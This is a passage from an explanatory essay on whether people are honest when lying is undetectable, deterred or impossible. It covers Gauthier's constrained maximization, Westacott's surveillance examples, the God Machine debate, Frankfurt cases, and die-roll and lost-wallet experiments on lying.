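| 0.90 | $1.64 | $1.16 |
| 0.75 | $1.40 | $1.40 |
| 0.60 | $1.16 | $1.64 |

The two types swap places as the chance falls from 0.9 to 0.6, even though everyone's payoffs from the lists themselves stay the same. The chance has to be above about 0.86 if only half the population is constrained, and above two thirds even if almost everyone is.

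### Is it enough to seem honest?

Gauthier's argument depends on how other people see you. According to Koons (1994), its central claim is that you are more likely to be *taken to be* a constrained maximizer if you really are one. The benefits go to people whom others take to be constrained, so someone who could get the same reputation more easily in another way would have no reason to acquire the disposition as well. Glaucon's unjust man is such a person, since everybody thinks he is just.

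Gauthier could reply that for most people the easiest way to seem honest is to be honest. The economist Robert Frank defended a similar view, arguing that feelings show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. But some people are much better at faking than others, and Gauthier's argument is supposed to convince each person individually. Suppose most people are easy to read, so that a is 0.9 and a constrained person expects $1.64, as in the table. A gifted liar who can fool more than 40 per cent of the constrained people he meets would expect more by cheating. So the better someone is at deceiving people, the less reason the argument gives him to be honest, even though gifted liars are the people one would most like it to convince.

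It is also unclear how well strangers can read one another. Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Deception and Reasons to Be Moral*, is one of several works that Mintoff cites as criticizing Gauthier's assumptions about this. The argument is strongest in a small trade where people have known each other for years, and much weaker between strangers who deal by letter. If people can only guess, a is 0.5 and the left-hand side of the condition is 1, while the right-hand side is never less than 2. A ring that hid its owner's character as well as his body would therefore defeat the argument. Gauthier goes further than Hobbes by showing that honesty can benefit a person even when nobody can prove a lie, but he hasn't answered Glaucon's challenge.

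The later model in *Translucent Players* (2016) shows how close translucency comes to ordinary deterrence. Its players believe, to some degree, that others can see through them. Their choices depend on what they believe would happen if they changed their plans, whether or not anyone can actually read them. Someone who tells the truth because he thinks a lie would show on his face is in much the same position as Ben, who tells the truth because he thinks the auditor's folder is full.

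Cooperation can still fail when everyone is perfectly transparent. Mintoff points out that if each person cooperates only when she expects the other to, each may wait for the other, and neither will send a true list. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximizers doesn't help, because the definition is circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for a separate trait, such as being ready to return cooperation when the other person has gone first. The bookkeepers could then look for someone who, after receiving a list she knew to be true, would still send a true one back. This seems to avoid the circularity, and is quite close to what people ordinarily mean by someone who keeps her word.

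Suppose all these problems can be solved and the disposition does pay. The other bookkeeper's true list has arrived, yours is still unsent, and a false one would earn you an extra dollar. Darwall (2022) explains that, for Gauthier, the correct theory of rational conduct is the one people should accept, which makes it rational to send the true list. Derek Parfit resisted this kind of step in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a man takes a drug that makes him irrational so that a robber's threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. Parfit seems right that a useful disposition can lead to acts that aren't themselves useful. This leaves the knave's question about the safe exception unanswered for someone who cares only about gain.

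### Can a disposition adopted for gain become honest?

Suppose Nora, a young bookkeeper, accepts Gauthier's argument and, out of self-interest, trains herself to keep her word. She may still become honest, because her reason for starting needn't be her motive later, when she is deciding what to say. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, which they have to start doing before they are just.

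But the disposition she set out to acquire is narrower than honesty. According to Mintoff, a constrained maximizer treats an uncooperative person just as a straightforward maximizer would. Nora would therefore send a false list to anyone she took for a cheat, whereas an honest person would probably refuse to swap. Gauthier's argument also gives her no reason to tell the truth to people who have nothing to offer her, such as a stranger asking for directions. Miller's definition requires an honest person's motives to cover all human beings, so to meet it Nora would have to come to care about more than Gauthier's argument gives her reason to.

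She would also have to stop depending on the calculation. Suppose that after ten years she takes a job abroad, where the chance that people read her correctly drops from 0.9 to 0.6. On the figures above, she would now do better as a straightforward maximizer. If she notices this and starts training herself to lie, she has only ever been prudent, like Ben, except that she applied her prudence to her habits rather than to each answer. But she may no longer want to change, because she has come to mind deceiving people. In that case she has become honest, and she has a reason she lacked at the start to tell the truth even when nobody can find out.

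## Is a person honest if lying has become pointless or impossible?

The ring of Gyges would let its owner do wrong without being punished. Philosophers have also imagined the opposite, a world where wrongdoing never benefits the wrongdoer or can't happen at all. Ben would never lie in such a world, but it is unclear whether that would make him honest. It is also unclear whether Ada, who would be honest anyway, could still get credit for her honesty there.

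### From Eden to the speed limiter

In his essay on surveillance, Westacott imagines that God points a security camera at the tree of knowledge. Eve reaches for the fruit, notices the camera and stops, so the Fall never happens. Westacott asks why God didn't do this. Protecting Eve's free will can't be the reason, because she would still have had a choice. He suggests that God wants people to make the right choices for the right reasons, and that fear of detection isn't one of them. An Eve who had held back out of fear would go back to the tree if a power cut turned off the camera.

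The power cut is a good test if Eve knows about it, because it removes the constraint without changing her values. But a person could also pass the test because they fear some other punishment. Esther, who believes that God punishes every lie, would leave the fruit alone during a power cut because she thinks God would still see her.

Westacott then describes the control of speeding in six stages:

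1. There are no rules, and people drive as fast as they like.
2. The government sets speed limits but doesn't enforce them, and many drivers ignore them.
3. Police patrols catch some speeders, but clever drivers learn where the police wait.
4. More police arrive, with radar. Some drivers buy devices to defeat it, some use cruise control, and others keep a nervous eye on the speedometer.
5. Cameras and satellites detect speeding automatically, and most people obey the law.
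6. Every car has a device that reads the local limit and stops the car from going any faster.

Stages three to five rely on deterrence, and stage six on prevention. Suppose getting home early is worth £5 to a driver and the fine for speeding is £100. Speeding pays as long as the chance of a fine is below 5 per cent. If cameras raise the chance to 90 per cent, the expected fine is £90 and speeding becomes "just stupid", as Westacott puts it, but the driver may care no more about pedestrians than before.

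At stage six, he can speed only by tampering with the device. Westacott compares such tampering to what Kant called "radical evil", which Westacott describes as a positive desire to do wrong. That comparison seems too harsh, because the driver may only be late for work. Kant meant something milder by the term, a tendency to put self-love ahead of the moral law.

Westacott sees two ways to judge this history. One view, which he thinks Plato and Hobbes would favour, is that surveillance builds character because it brings duty and self-interest together until obeying the rules becomes a habit. The other, Kantian view is that people grow morally by trying to want only to do what is right, even though no one fully succeeds. If they rarely have to choose between duty and self-interest, they stop trying and end up "on moral autopilot".

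### Four replies and two colleges

Westacott considers four replies to the Kantian worry. The first is that it is academic, because even closely watched people will face hard choices about how to treat their family and friends. The second is that the worry resembles Nietzsche's complaint that long periods of peace shrink the soul by giving people few chances to be heroic, and that a world with less moral struggle is simply more pleasant. The third, blunter reply is that only behaviour matters. The fourth is that Kantians might welcome surveillance, because the habits it produces can become so deep that wrongdoing is inconceivable. Westacott says he assumes it will never occur to his own children to mug old ladies, rather than hoping they will remember their duty not to.

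The comparison with heroism is weaker than it looks. Soldiers have little use for battlefield courage when there are no battles, but a society full of cameras would still need people to be honest about things cameras can't record, such as whether Ben really expects a customer with an overdue bill to pay it.

The reply about habit is better, but wrongdoing can be unthinkable for different reasons. Westacott's children presumably never think of mugging an old lady because they would hate to hurt her. A student might never think of cheating because he has learned that it doesn't work, just as nobody thinks of paying for lunch with toy money. If the cameras failed, he might well start to think of cheating.

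Westacott answers all four replies with two imaginary colleges. Scrutiny College has several cameras in every examination room, jams mobile phones, writes its own software for detecting plagiarism, and expels students for a first offence. It has less cheating than any other campus in the country, and after a while students stop considering it. At Probity College, students sign a pledge of integrity every year. Their teachers often set take-home exams, leave the room during other exams, and don't use plagiarism software. Westacott asks which college you would rather attend, or recommend to your children. He asks the same about two companies, one of which monitors all its employees' computers, and about parents who track a teenager's phone.

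Westacott expects most people to be uneasy about Scrutiny College. He thinks this shows that the Kantian ideal still appeals to them, since they would have less reason to mind if moral character didn't matter. He accepts closer surveillance by governments and employers, because people don't generally expect either to improve anyone's character. But many people think a college should help its students to grow morally, and most think a family should. Children need to learn what it is like to break a rule and get away with it. Westacott mentions Wordsworth, who as a boy took a rowing boat one evening without permission. Nobody caught him, but he came to see that his choices had a moral side.

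Westacott thinks surveillance sometimes reinforces good habits until they become second nature, and sometimes hinders moral development by steering people away from doing right for its own sake. He admits that the Kantian ideal is utopian, but still thinks it is useful as a guide.

### What the colleges test

The legal philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, doubts that the college example supports Westacott's conclusion. He would rather attend a college that doesn't tolerate cheating, partly because a degree from a college with low standards makes a poor impression on employers. One of his readers replied that surveillance makes a poor impression too, because people take it as a sign that the students can't be trusted. Danaher also says that he never worried about being caught as a student, because cheating never occurred to him. So preferring Scrutiny College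 doesn't show that someone needs its cameras to stay honest.

A preference for Probity College is just as hard to interpret, because people could choose it for reasons that have nothing to do with why the students at either college refrain from cheating. Some would dislike being filmed even if they had nothing to hide. Others would find the cameras insulting, or worry that the software might wrongly accuse them. Westacott doesn't say how much cheating goes on at Probity, so people will also guess differently about that, and how well real honour codes work is a separate question.

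A fairer test would make the colleges differ only in why most of their students don't cheat. Suppose that North College and South College have the same cameras, software and penalties, so their students have equally little privacy and face equal distrust. One student in a hundred cheats at each, and employers value their degrees equally. The other 99 at North are afraid of expulsion and would cheat if the cameras failed, while the other 99 at South think cheating is wrong and wouldn't.

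Many people would probably still choose South, but their reason might be practical. The cameras cover only the exams, so a North student might still invent experimental results for a joint project or take other people's food from a shared kitchen. To remove this reason too, suppose that unfailing cameras will follow the students of both colleges everywhere for the rest of their lives, and that all the students will behave equally well. The choice of college now seems to matter much less, which suggests that much of Probity's appeal comes from expecting its students to be reliable where nobody is watching. But most people would presumably still prefer to be a South student, or to marry one, so they seem to value the motive itself as well.

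### The God Machine

At all of these colleges, a student willing to risk expulsion can still cheat. Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagine a device that would leave people no such option. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes the God Machine as a computer that monitors everybody's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds without their noticing. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, or has just decided to, the machine makes him change his mind or forget about it. It does the same for torture, rape and other grossly immoral acts, but it doesn't interfere with smaller wrongs such as petty theft. Persson and Savulescu think interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it.

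By this standard, the God Machine would not intervene in Ben's case, because a false date on a repair bill is far less serious than murder. Applying the idea to ordinary lies therefore goes beyond the case that Savulescu and Persson defend. But suppose a *truth machine* worked on lies in the same way. The auditor has no records, and Ben is about to decide to say January. The machine makes him decide on December instead, and he says December without noticing anything odd.

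The truth machine interferes with Ben more deeply than accounting software that locks the date of every bill, because it restricts what he can decide as well as what he can do. With the software, he can still decide to enter January, and then find that he can't. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, describes this as the difference between freedom of action and freedom of choice. One of his examples comes from Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which a violent young man called Alex has a treatment that makes him sick whenever he starts to form an intention to hurt someone. Pugh thinks this restricts Alex's freedom of action, whereas a treatment that changed Alex's feelings so that he never decided to be violent would restrict his freedom of choice.

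### Harris and the freedom to fall

The best-known critic of the God Machine is the philosopher John Harris. Before Savulescu and Persson described it, his *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) had already argued against using biotechnology to make people behave better. Harris borrowed a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man able to stand but "free to fall". He thinks both autonomy and virtue require the freedom to choose to do wrong. For him, being good means choosing, on the basis of evidence and argument, not to do wrong, so someone who merely happens to do no wrong isn't good.

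Persson and Savulescu reply that people would lose very little freedom and gain much more safety. People could still learn from smaller wrongs, such as evading tax, and whatever a murderer or torturer might learn from his crime doesn't justify the harm to the victim. They cite Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes parents abusing their small daughter and asks why anyone should have to know good and evil if it takes such suffering. They add that laws already limit people's freedom to protect others, though they accept that the machine goes further, because people can break a law.

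This reply would not work nearly as well for the truth machine. Most lies do little harm, and in a diary study by DePaulo and colleagues, nearly every participant told at least one in a week. The machine would therefore interfere with almost everybody, mostly to prevent small harms. It would also prevent some of the smaller wrongs that people are supposed to learn from. If it blocked every lie, it would even stop someone from lying to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding.

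Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, also argues that a constraint can harm people even if it never stops them from doing anything. In one example, somebody secretly cancels your passport, but you never try to travel. In another, a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case her life becomes unbearable. The machine swaps them for sugar pills, but she dies without ever wanting them. In a third, the machine erases Harris's Italian while he sleeps, and he never has occasion to speak it again. Harris thinks the people in these cases have clearly lost something.

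Sparrow makes a related criticism in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, using Pettit's example of the slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. Even if the God Machine only ever interferes with murderous motives, it could control any motive, so Sparrow thinks it dominates everyone and "removes their freedom altogether". "Altogether" may be too strong, but he and Harris both seem right that a constraint can make people less free even when it isn't acting on them.

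Being unable to lie doesn't necessarily make a person less honest. A man who stays at home to look after his mother is a good son, even if somebody has cancelled his passport. A slave can be honest with his master, although he isn't free. Harris himself writes in *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014), which Pugh quotes, "The issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty."

But Harris also claims that the God Machine threatens the moral responsibility of people who never choose to do wrong. On Pugh's reading, this is because Harris thinks people are responsible only if their decisions affect what happens. Under the truth machine, the auditor would hear "December" whatever Ada decided. That would make Ada's honesty less useful to the auditor, but it doesn't seem to make her less honest. If a witness truthfully describes an accident that turns out to be on film, we don't think she is less honest just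 because the court would have found out anyway.

### Little Alex

Hauskeller (2017), in *Is It Desirable to Be Able to Do the Undesirable?*, defends the freedom to do wrong with an argument named after Alex, the young man in Burgess's novel. Alex's treatment stops him from hurting people, but many readers don't think it makes him any better. Hauskeller admits that it is hard to see how a world without moral evil could be worse than one where people are free to do evil and do it. He still argues that it can be, which commits him to the seemingly paradoxical view that the bad is sometimes better than the good.

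Danaher (2018) thinks the argument fails. He sees reasons to doubt that moral enhancement undermines moral freedom at all. He also argues that Hauskeller treats this freedom as good in itself, when it is more likely an "axiological catalyst", which roughly means that it makes good acts better and bad acts worse but has no value of its own.

Some invented numbers show what this would mean for lies. Suppose that a truthful answer is worth 1 if the truth machine guarantees it and 2 if the speaker gives it freely, and that a free lie is worth −2. With the machine, the average value of an answer is 1. Without it, if a share p of answers are true, the average is:

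> 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2

This average is more than 1 only if p is above 0.75. If 90 per cent of answers are true, the average is 1.6, and people are better off without the machine. If only 70 per cent are true, the average is 0.8, and they would be better off with the machine. So, on Danaher's view, whether the freedom to lie is worth having depends on how people use it. That seems more plausible than Hauskeller's view, at least for lying. People may well admire Ada more because she could have lied, but few would think a swindler's lies any better because he told them freely.

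### Frankfurt's intervener

Harris's claim about responsibility resembles a principle that many philosophers have accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) discusses it in detail. Put roughly, it holds that:

> People are morally responsible for an action only if they were able to act differently.

If this is true, Ada gets no credit for telling the truth under the truth machine, because she couldn't have lied. *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) argued that it is false.

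He began with cases in which Jones has already decided to do something for his own reasons when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, Jones panics, forgets his reasons and acts out of fear. In another, the threat would have been enough to make him do it, but he acts on his original decision. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* explain that a threat excuses people only if it is what moves them, so it doesn't excuse Jones in the second version. But the notes also raise a possible objection, that Jones could have done otherwise because he could have defied the threat and accepted the penalty.

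Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing and can make him do it. Black would rather not intervene unless he has to, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will step in only if Jones is going to decide against it. Jones decides to do what Black wants, so Black never acts. Jones could not have done otherwise, but it would be strange to give him any less praise or blame than if Black had not been there.

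Persson and Savulescu use the same idea to defend the God Machine. They imagine a "freaky mechanism" in your brain that would stop you from deciding to do wrong. If you decide to do right without its help, they see no reason to deny you praise. Harris replies that you are then like someone who isn't free to leave a room because, unknown to her, the door is locked. Persson and Savulescu answer that a person who wants to stay does so freely. Suppose she could try the door but doesn't bother because she is happy where she is. It would be odd if her staying were free or unfree depending on a lock she had chosen not to check.

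In reply, Harris cites John Locke, who used the example first. Locke thought the man in the room stays voluntarily but isn't at liberty to leave. That seems the best description, and it makes each side partly right. Ada isn't at liberty to lie under the truth machine, but she tells the truth voluntarily, which is what matters for her honesty.

One can reject Frankfurt's conclusion, which Harris calls highly controversial, and still give Ada credit. Pugh describes a view on which responsibility requires an alternative, but a modest one is enough. The auditor will hear "December" whatever Ada does, but she can control whether the answer comes from her or from the machine, because the machine would take over if she began to decide to say "January."

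### Could anyone praise Ada?

A different problem is that nobody could tell whether Ada deserved the credit. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment and what they reveal* (Young, 2020) includes the objection that people seem unable to give warranted praise, to others or themselves, for not doing grossly immoral things. The same difficulty would arise with lies. Ada remembers deciding on December, but so does Ben, because the machine works without his noticing, so neither could be sure the decision was their own. They would still differ, even if nobody could detect how.

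Young also questions whether the God Machine makes sense, because philosophers usually explain intentions by beliefs and desires. Ben wants the bonus and believes that saying January will get it. If the machine changes his decision but leaves that belief and desire in place, it is hard to see what he could think he is doing when he says December. The machine might also have to give him a reason, such as a sudden concern for the auditor.

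### Constraints that work and constraints that stand idle

Frankfurt's distinction between a threat that moves Jones and one that doesn't applies to both kinds of external constraint. Deterrence and prevention can each either cause a truthful answer or stand idle while the speaker tells the truth for her own reasons. That gives four cases:

| | The constraint does the work | The constraint stands idle |
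|---|---|---|
| **Deterrence** | Ben says December because the auditor has the bank's records. | The auditor has the records, but Ada says December because she doesn't want to deceive her. |
| **Prevention** | The auditor has no records. Ben is about to decide on January, and the truth machine makes him decide on December. | The truth machine is running, but Ada decides on December without its help. |

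Ada seems honest in both of her cases, and Ben seems honest in neither of his. All four cases involve a constraint, so the constraint can't be what makes an answer dishonest. Honesty seems to depend on whether the speaker gives the answer because they care about the truth.

It matters less whether the constraint deters a lie or prevents it. When the records deter Ben, he works out for himself that lying would be unwise, so he deserves some credit for prudence. He deserves no such credit when the machine changes his decision. Persson and Savulescu agree that their mechanism isn't a moral enhancement, because it doesn't strengthen anyone's motivation to do right.

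The claim about explanation is easier to apply to answers than to people. Ben might tell one auditor the truth out of pity, uninfluenced by her records, and lie to the next. To judge Ben himself, we also need to know what would explain his answers in other situations, including some where nothing constrains him.

Some answers fall between the two columns. Suppose that Sam, another bookkeeper, would lose a £1,000 bonus by saying December. He would give up £600 out of regard for the truth and another £600 out of fear of the auditor's records. Together these motives outweigh the bonus, so he tells the truth, but neither would have been enough by itself. Without the records, he would lie for £1,000 but not for £500. It seems right to call Sam somewhat honest and his answer partly honest. If he had been willing to give up £1,200 out of regard for the truth alone, he would have said December with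 or without the records.

Constraints that people choose for themselves are a harder case. Ruth typed January before changing it to December, and she may not trust herself to change it next time. Suppose she asks the firm to lock the dates on all her bills. Next December she badly wants the bonus again and tries to enter January, but the software won't let her. Her entry is true only because the software stopped her, so by the simple test it isn't honest. But the lock is there only because she cares about the truth, and her honesty depends on why the constraint is there as well as what it does. Sparrow accepts that changing one's own motives can respect one's autonomy, and compares it to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Ruth is less honest than Ada, who doesn't need the lock, but more honest than a bookkeeper whose firm imposed it on her.

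The same question arises if the machine makes Ben care about not deceiving people and then switches off permanently. Suppose an auditor who has no records asks him a year later when the bill came, and he truthfully says December because he doesn't want to mislead her. His answer comes from his own regard for the truth, but the machine gave him that regard.

Some philosophers would say that the motive isn't really Ben's. Pugh describes a view on which a desire is inauthentic if it bypassed the person's capacity for reason when it formed. Sparrow contrasts this kind of manipulation with moral education, in which teachers must be ready to justify what they teach and pupils can argue back. But children also acquire much of their character before they can argue with anyone. Pugh mentions another account, from the philosopher David DeGrazia, on which the new motive would be Ben's own provided that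 he identifies with it and wouldn't feel alienated from it if he carefully considered where it came from.

How Ben acts on the motive seems to matter more than where it came from. Sparrow argues that acting for the right reasons involves responding in the right way in different situations. If Ben can now see that "I entered it on 4 January" would mislead the auditor, and knows that he owes no such care to a murderer looking for a victim, he seems to have become honest. He deserves no credit for the change, and he could fairly complain that nobody asked him first. If the machine had made him care for only ten seconds, just long enough to answer the auditor, he would still have told her the truth out of concern for her, but he would be no more honest than before.

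## What do people do when their honesty cannot be checked?

Glaucon predicted that a just man with a ring of invisibility would behave like an unjust one. Researchers can test a mild version of this by letting people tell a small, profitable lie that nobody could prove. The results fall between the near-universal lying that Glaucon's view implies and the very rare lying we would expect if most people were like Ada.

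### A private roll of a die

*Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008) introduced the best-known method. Students in Zurich who had just finished another experiment each got a die and instructions on a screen. Their pay for filling in a questionnaire depended on their first roll. A roll of 1 to 5 earned that number of Swiss francs, then worth about 80 US cents each, and a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and encouraged students to keep rolling, supposedly to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing did not reveal the first roll. The students then typed in a number as their first roll, which the experimenters could not check.

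If everyone had been honest, each payoff would have come up about one time in six, or 16.7 per cent. The 389 students who were doing the task for the first time claimed:

| Francs claimed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |

Students who really rolled a five had no reason to say anything else, so they account for about 16.7 of the 35 per cent at the top. The rest must come from the 83.3 per cent who rolled something lower:

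> share of the others who claimed a five = (35.0 − 16.7) / (100 − 16.7) = about 22 per cent

The share of students who claimed zero, at the bottom of the table, can be used to estimate how many were honest. Nobody gains by claiming zero, so these students had presumably rolled a six and admitted it. About 16.7 per cent of all the students must have rolled a six, but only 6.4 per cent said so, so about 39 per cent of those who rolled a six told the truth. If luck with the die is unrelated to character, about 39 per cent of the whole group would have told the truth whatever they rolled. This estimate rests on only 25 students, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 24 to 53 per cent.

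These figures describe a group and can't identify individual liars. Of the 136 students who claimed a five, about 65 had probably rolled one, but nobody can tell which 65. If Ada and Ben had both taken part and both claimed a five, the researchers could say only that each had slightly less than an even chance of having told the truth. The method has this limit because the privacy that let students lie safely also hid which of them lied. A student who claimed zero was almost certainly honest about that roll, but one roll is little evidence of how honest the student is in general.

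### What happens when researchers pool the results

*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), by Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If people misreported private information whenever it paid, as economists had long assumed, participants would have given up nothing.

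In the same year, *The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, analysed 558 experiments with 44,050 choices and four kinds of task. Besides die rolls, the tasks included private coin flips, where one side wins a prize and the other wins nothing. In sender–receiver games, one player tells a second which of two options pays the second player more, and the first earns more if the second follows false advice. In matrix tasks, people search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to ten, then report how many grids they solved.

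| Task | Share of people who lied | Share of the possible gain from lying that people took |
|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | 51% | 51% |
| Coin flip | 30% | 31% |
| Die roll | 52% | 30% |
| Matrix task | 48% | 17% |

About as many people lied in matrix tasks as in die-roll tasks, but their lies were smaller. One likely reason is that a big lie is harder to believe in a matrix task. Anyone can roll the best number, but in 91 per cent of the matrix experiments no participant actually solved every grid.

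Lying differed little by sex or age. About 42 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women lied, and each extra year of age lowered the chance of lying by about 0.3 percentage points. The setting made more difference, with the share of liars 15 percentage points lower in field experiments than in laboratories after allowing for other factors. Among the experiments that deliberately varied the reward, larger rewards increased lying only in sender–receiver games. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had also tripled the payoffs and still found honest students, full liars and partial liars.

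Some participants may have suspected that their answers could be checked. In three quarters of the matrix experiments, researchers let people think their answers were untraceable when they weren't. People lied less in these experiments, and Gerlach and colleagues suggest that participants may have grown suspicious. A participant who suspects a hidden code on her answer sheet is in Ben's position, whether or not the code exists.

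The averages should be read with caution. Joe, Leif and Uri (2023), in *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, examined a few studies that the meta-analysis had coded as finding that everybody lied or that nobody did. In one of them, 60 students flipped a coin four times in private and earned a euro for each tail they reported. Nobody reported zero tails, so the meta-analysis counted all 60 as liars. But only about four of them would be expected to flip zero tails. Even if just half the students had been willing to lie, there would be about a 15 per cent chance that nobody would report zero tails.

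At the other extreme, none of 12 Franciscan nuns claimed either of the two best-paying numbers. Most of the coin-flip results with no apparent lying came from one project that offered people in 16 countries a Lindt chocolate. It had three versions in each country, so it entered the average 48 times. Counting it once would raise the share of coin-flip liars from 30 to 35 per cent. Joe and colleagues conclude that such averages mostly reflect which experiments researchers happened to run. Gerlach and colleagues corrected two errors and replied that more people still lie about dice (50 per cent) than about coins (30 per cent).

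Both sides could accept that in most of these experiments some people lie and others don't. They could also accept that the proportions vary with the task, so we can't use a single number to describe how honest people are when nobody can check.

### Why people lie less than they could

More than a quarter of the Zurich students claimed to have rolled a four, when only a sixth should have rolled one. Some of them must have lied to get four francs when they could have claimed five, which neither a purely selfish person nor an honest one would do.

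One explanation is that a four looks more believable. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked another 60 people to guess what the students had claimed. Of the 41 who had never taken part before, 25 didn't expect fours to be unusually common, so claiming a four would have hidden a lie fairly well. If partial liars are trying to hide their lies from the experimenter, his opinion is a weak external constraint on them, even though he can't prove they lied.

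To test whether concern for the experimenter's opinion kept students from lying fully, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi compared two ways of returning the money. Each student took an envelope containing five one-franc coins, was told to keep what the die had earned, and sealed the rest in a second envelope. In one condition, students left that envelope on their desks, where the experimenter could see how much each had taken. In the other, they dropped it into a box by the door, so nobody could know. With the box, 33 per cent of 137 students took all five coins and 24 per cent took four. With the desks, the figures for 140 students were 29 and 29 per cent. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Because some students still lied only partially when nobody else could know, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi think people are mainly protecting their opinion of themselves.

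Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, found evidence that people also care whether others think they are honest. Participants drew a number at random and reported any number they liked, and their pay depended only on the report. The experimenter could verify the number drawn in one condition but not in the other. The most common lie was to claim the maximum, but more people told partial lies when the experimenter couldn't see the truth. This makes sense if partial liars want others to believe them. For someone who drew a two, claiming a seven earns less than claiming a ten but looks less suspicious if the experimenter can't see the draw. If the experimenter can see it, both claims are equally obvious lies.

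These findings are compatible, and Abeler and colleagues also concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. The envelope experiment shows that wanting to look honest to others isn't the only reason people hold back from lying, though the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Some of the restraint may have nothing to do with honesty. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi let 34 students choose any payment from zero to five francs, with no die roll to report, five of them took less than the maximum, perhaps because they didn't want to seem greedy.

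Some people will accept a smaller prize to avoid being watched. In a German experiment that Joe and colleagues describe, students could roll a die in front of the experimenter and win €2 if a certain number came up, or roll in private and win only €1. An honest person has no financial reason to choose the private roll, but 47 per cent of the students did, and almost all of them claimed to have won. Choosing it was close to buying Gyges' ring, and slightly more than half the students declined. Some of them may have been honest, while others may have disliked making their intention to cheat so obvious.

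### Lost wallets

Someone who lies about a die roll takes money from a research budget and may feel that nobody is harmed. Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd studied something closer to everyday life in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019). According to PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets*, the team planted 17,303 wallets in 355 cities. An assistant handed each wallet to an employee at the front desk of a hotel, bank, museum or similar place, said he had found it in the street, and hurried away. The wallets were transparent cases containing a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's email address, and most also held a key. Some contained the equivalent of $13.45 and others no money. The researchers waited to see who would write to the owner.

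In 38 of the 40 countries, people returned wallets with money more often than wallets without it, though most experts and members of the public had expected the opposite. Nairobi News' *People likelier to return wallets with more cash, new study shows* gives the overall return rates as 51 per cent with money and 40 per cent without. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the team also tried wallets holding $94.15, and the rate rose from 61 per cent with the smaller sum to 72 per cent.

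People returned wallets containing money more often than empty ones. The researchers' abstract, reprinted in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Civic Honesty around the Globe*, attributes this to concern for the owner and reluctance to see oneself as a thief. People also returned wallets with a key more often than those without one, which suggests that they cared about the owner, since a key is useless to anyone else. Keeping $94 feels like stealing, while someone who forgets about an empty wallet can call it laziness.

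Fear of punishment could also explain part of the result, because keeping cash is a more serious offence than ignoring a shopping list. However, the team found no sign that people behaved differently near security cameras or colleagues. A more damaging problem is that the study measured honesty only by whether people emailed the owner. A later replication in China, which had come last in the original ranking, found that many people who never wrote to the owner had kept the wallet safe for him to collect. The comparison between wallets with and without money is therefore more trustworthy than the ranking of countries.

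Returning a wallet also may not be honesty in the same sense as truthfully reporting a die roll. An employee can quietly keep a wallet without saying anything false. In *Motivation and the Virtue of Honesty*, Miller notes that theft without deception is a difficulty for his own definition of honesty. One idea he considers is that the "facts" an honest person doesn't distort might include moral facts, such as whose money it is. If they don't, the wallet study may be better evidence of respect for property, or kindness, than of honesty.

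### Are the same people honest everywhere?

In most of these experiments, each person makes one decision. If half the people lie, the group could be half honest people and half liars, or it could be made up of people who each lie about half the time. Researchers have to test the same people more than once to tell which is true.

By accident, 111 of the Zurich students took part twice. In their first session 52 per cent claimed a four or a five, and in their second 77 per cent did. This may be partly because they had learned that nobody checked their claims. But individual differences persisted to some extent. Of the 35 students who claimed a five the first time, 66 per cent claimed one again. Of the 53 who had claimed three or less, 38 per cent moved up to a five. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that 27 per cent of the repeaters were still honest the second time by one method, and at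 least 35 per cent by another.

In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave almost 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal. In one test, children marked their own papers after the researchers had secretly recorded the original answers. In others, they could peek during party games when their eyes were supposed to be shut, or keep a coin left in a puzzle box. Children who cheated on one classroom test often cheated on a similar one. But the average correlation between different kinds of test was only about 0.23, so a child's behaviour on one accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation on another.

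Hartshorne and May concluded that children don't have a general trait of honesty, only habits tied to particular situations. The philosopher John Doris built on this in *Lack of Character* (2002), one of the main works of *situationism*, the view that circumstances, sometimes trivial ones, influence behaviour much more than people suppose. Doris accepts that people differ in stable ways, but he thinks the differences are mostly local, so that a girl might be reliably honest about test answers but not about money. If so, simply calling her "honest" is likely to mislead. Doris's view threatens any account of honesty as a broad disposition, including Miller's.

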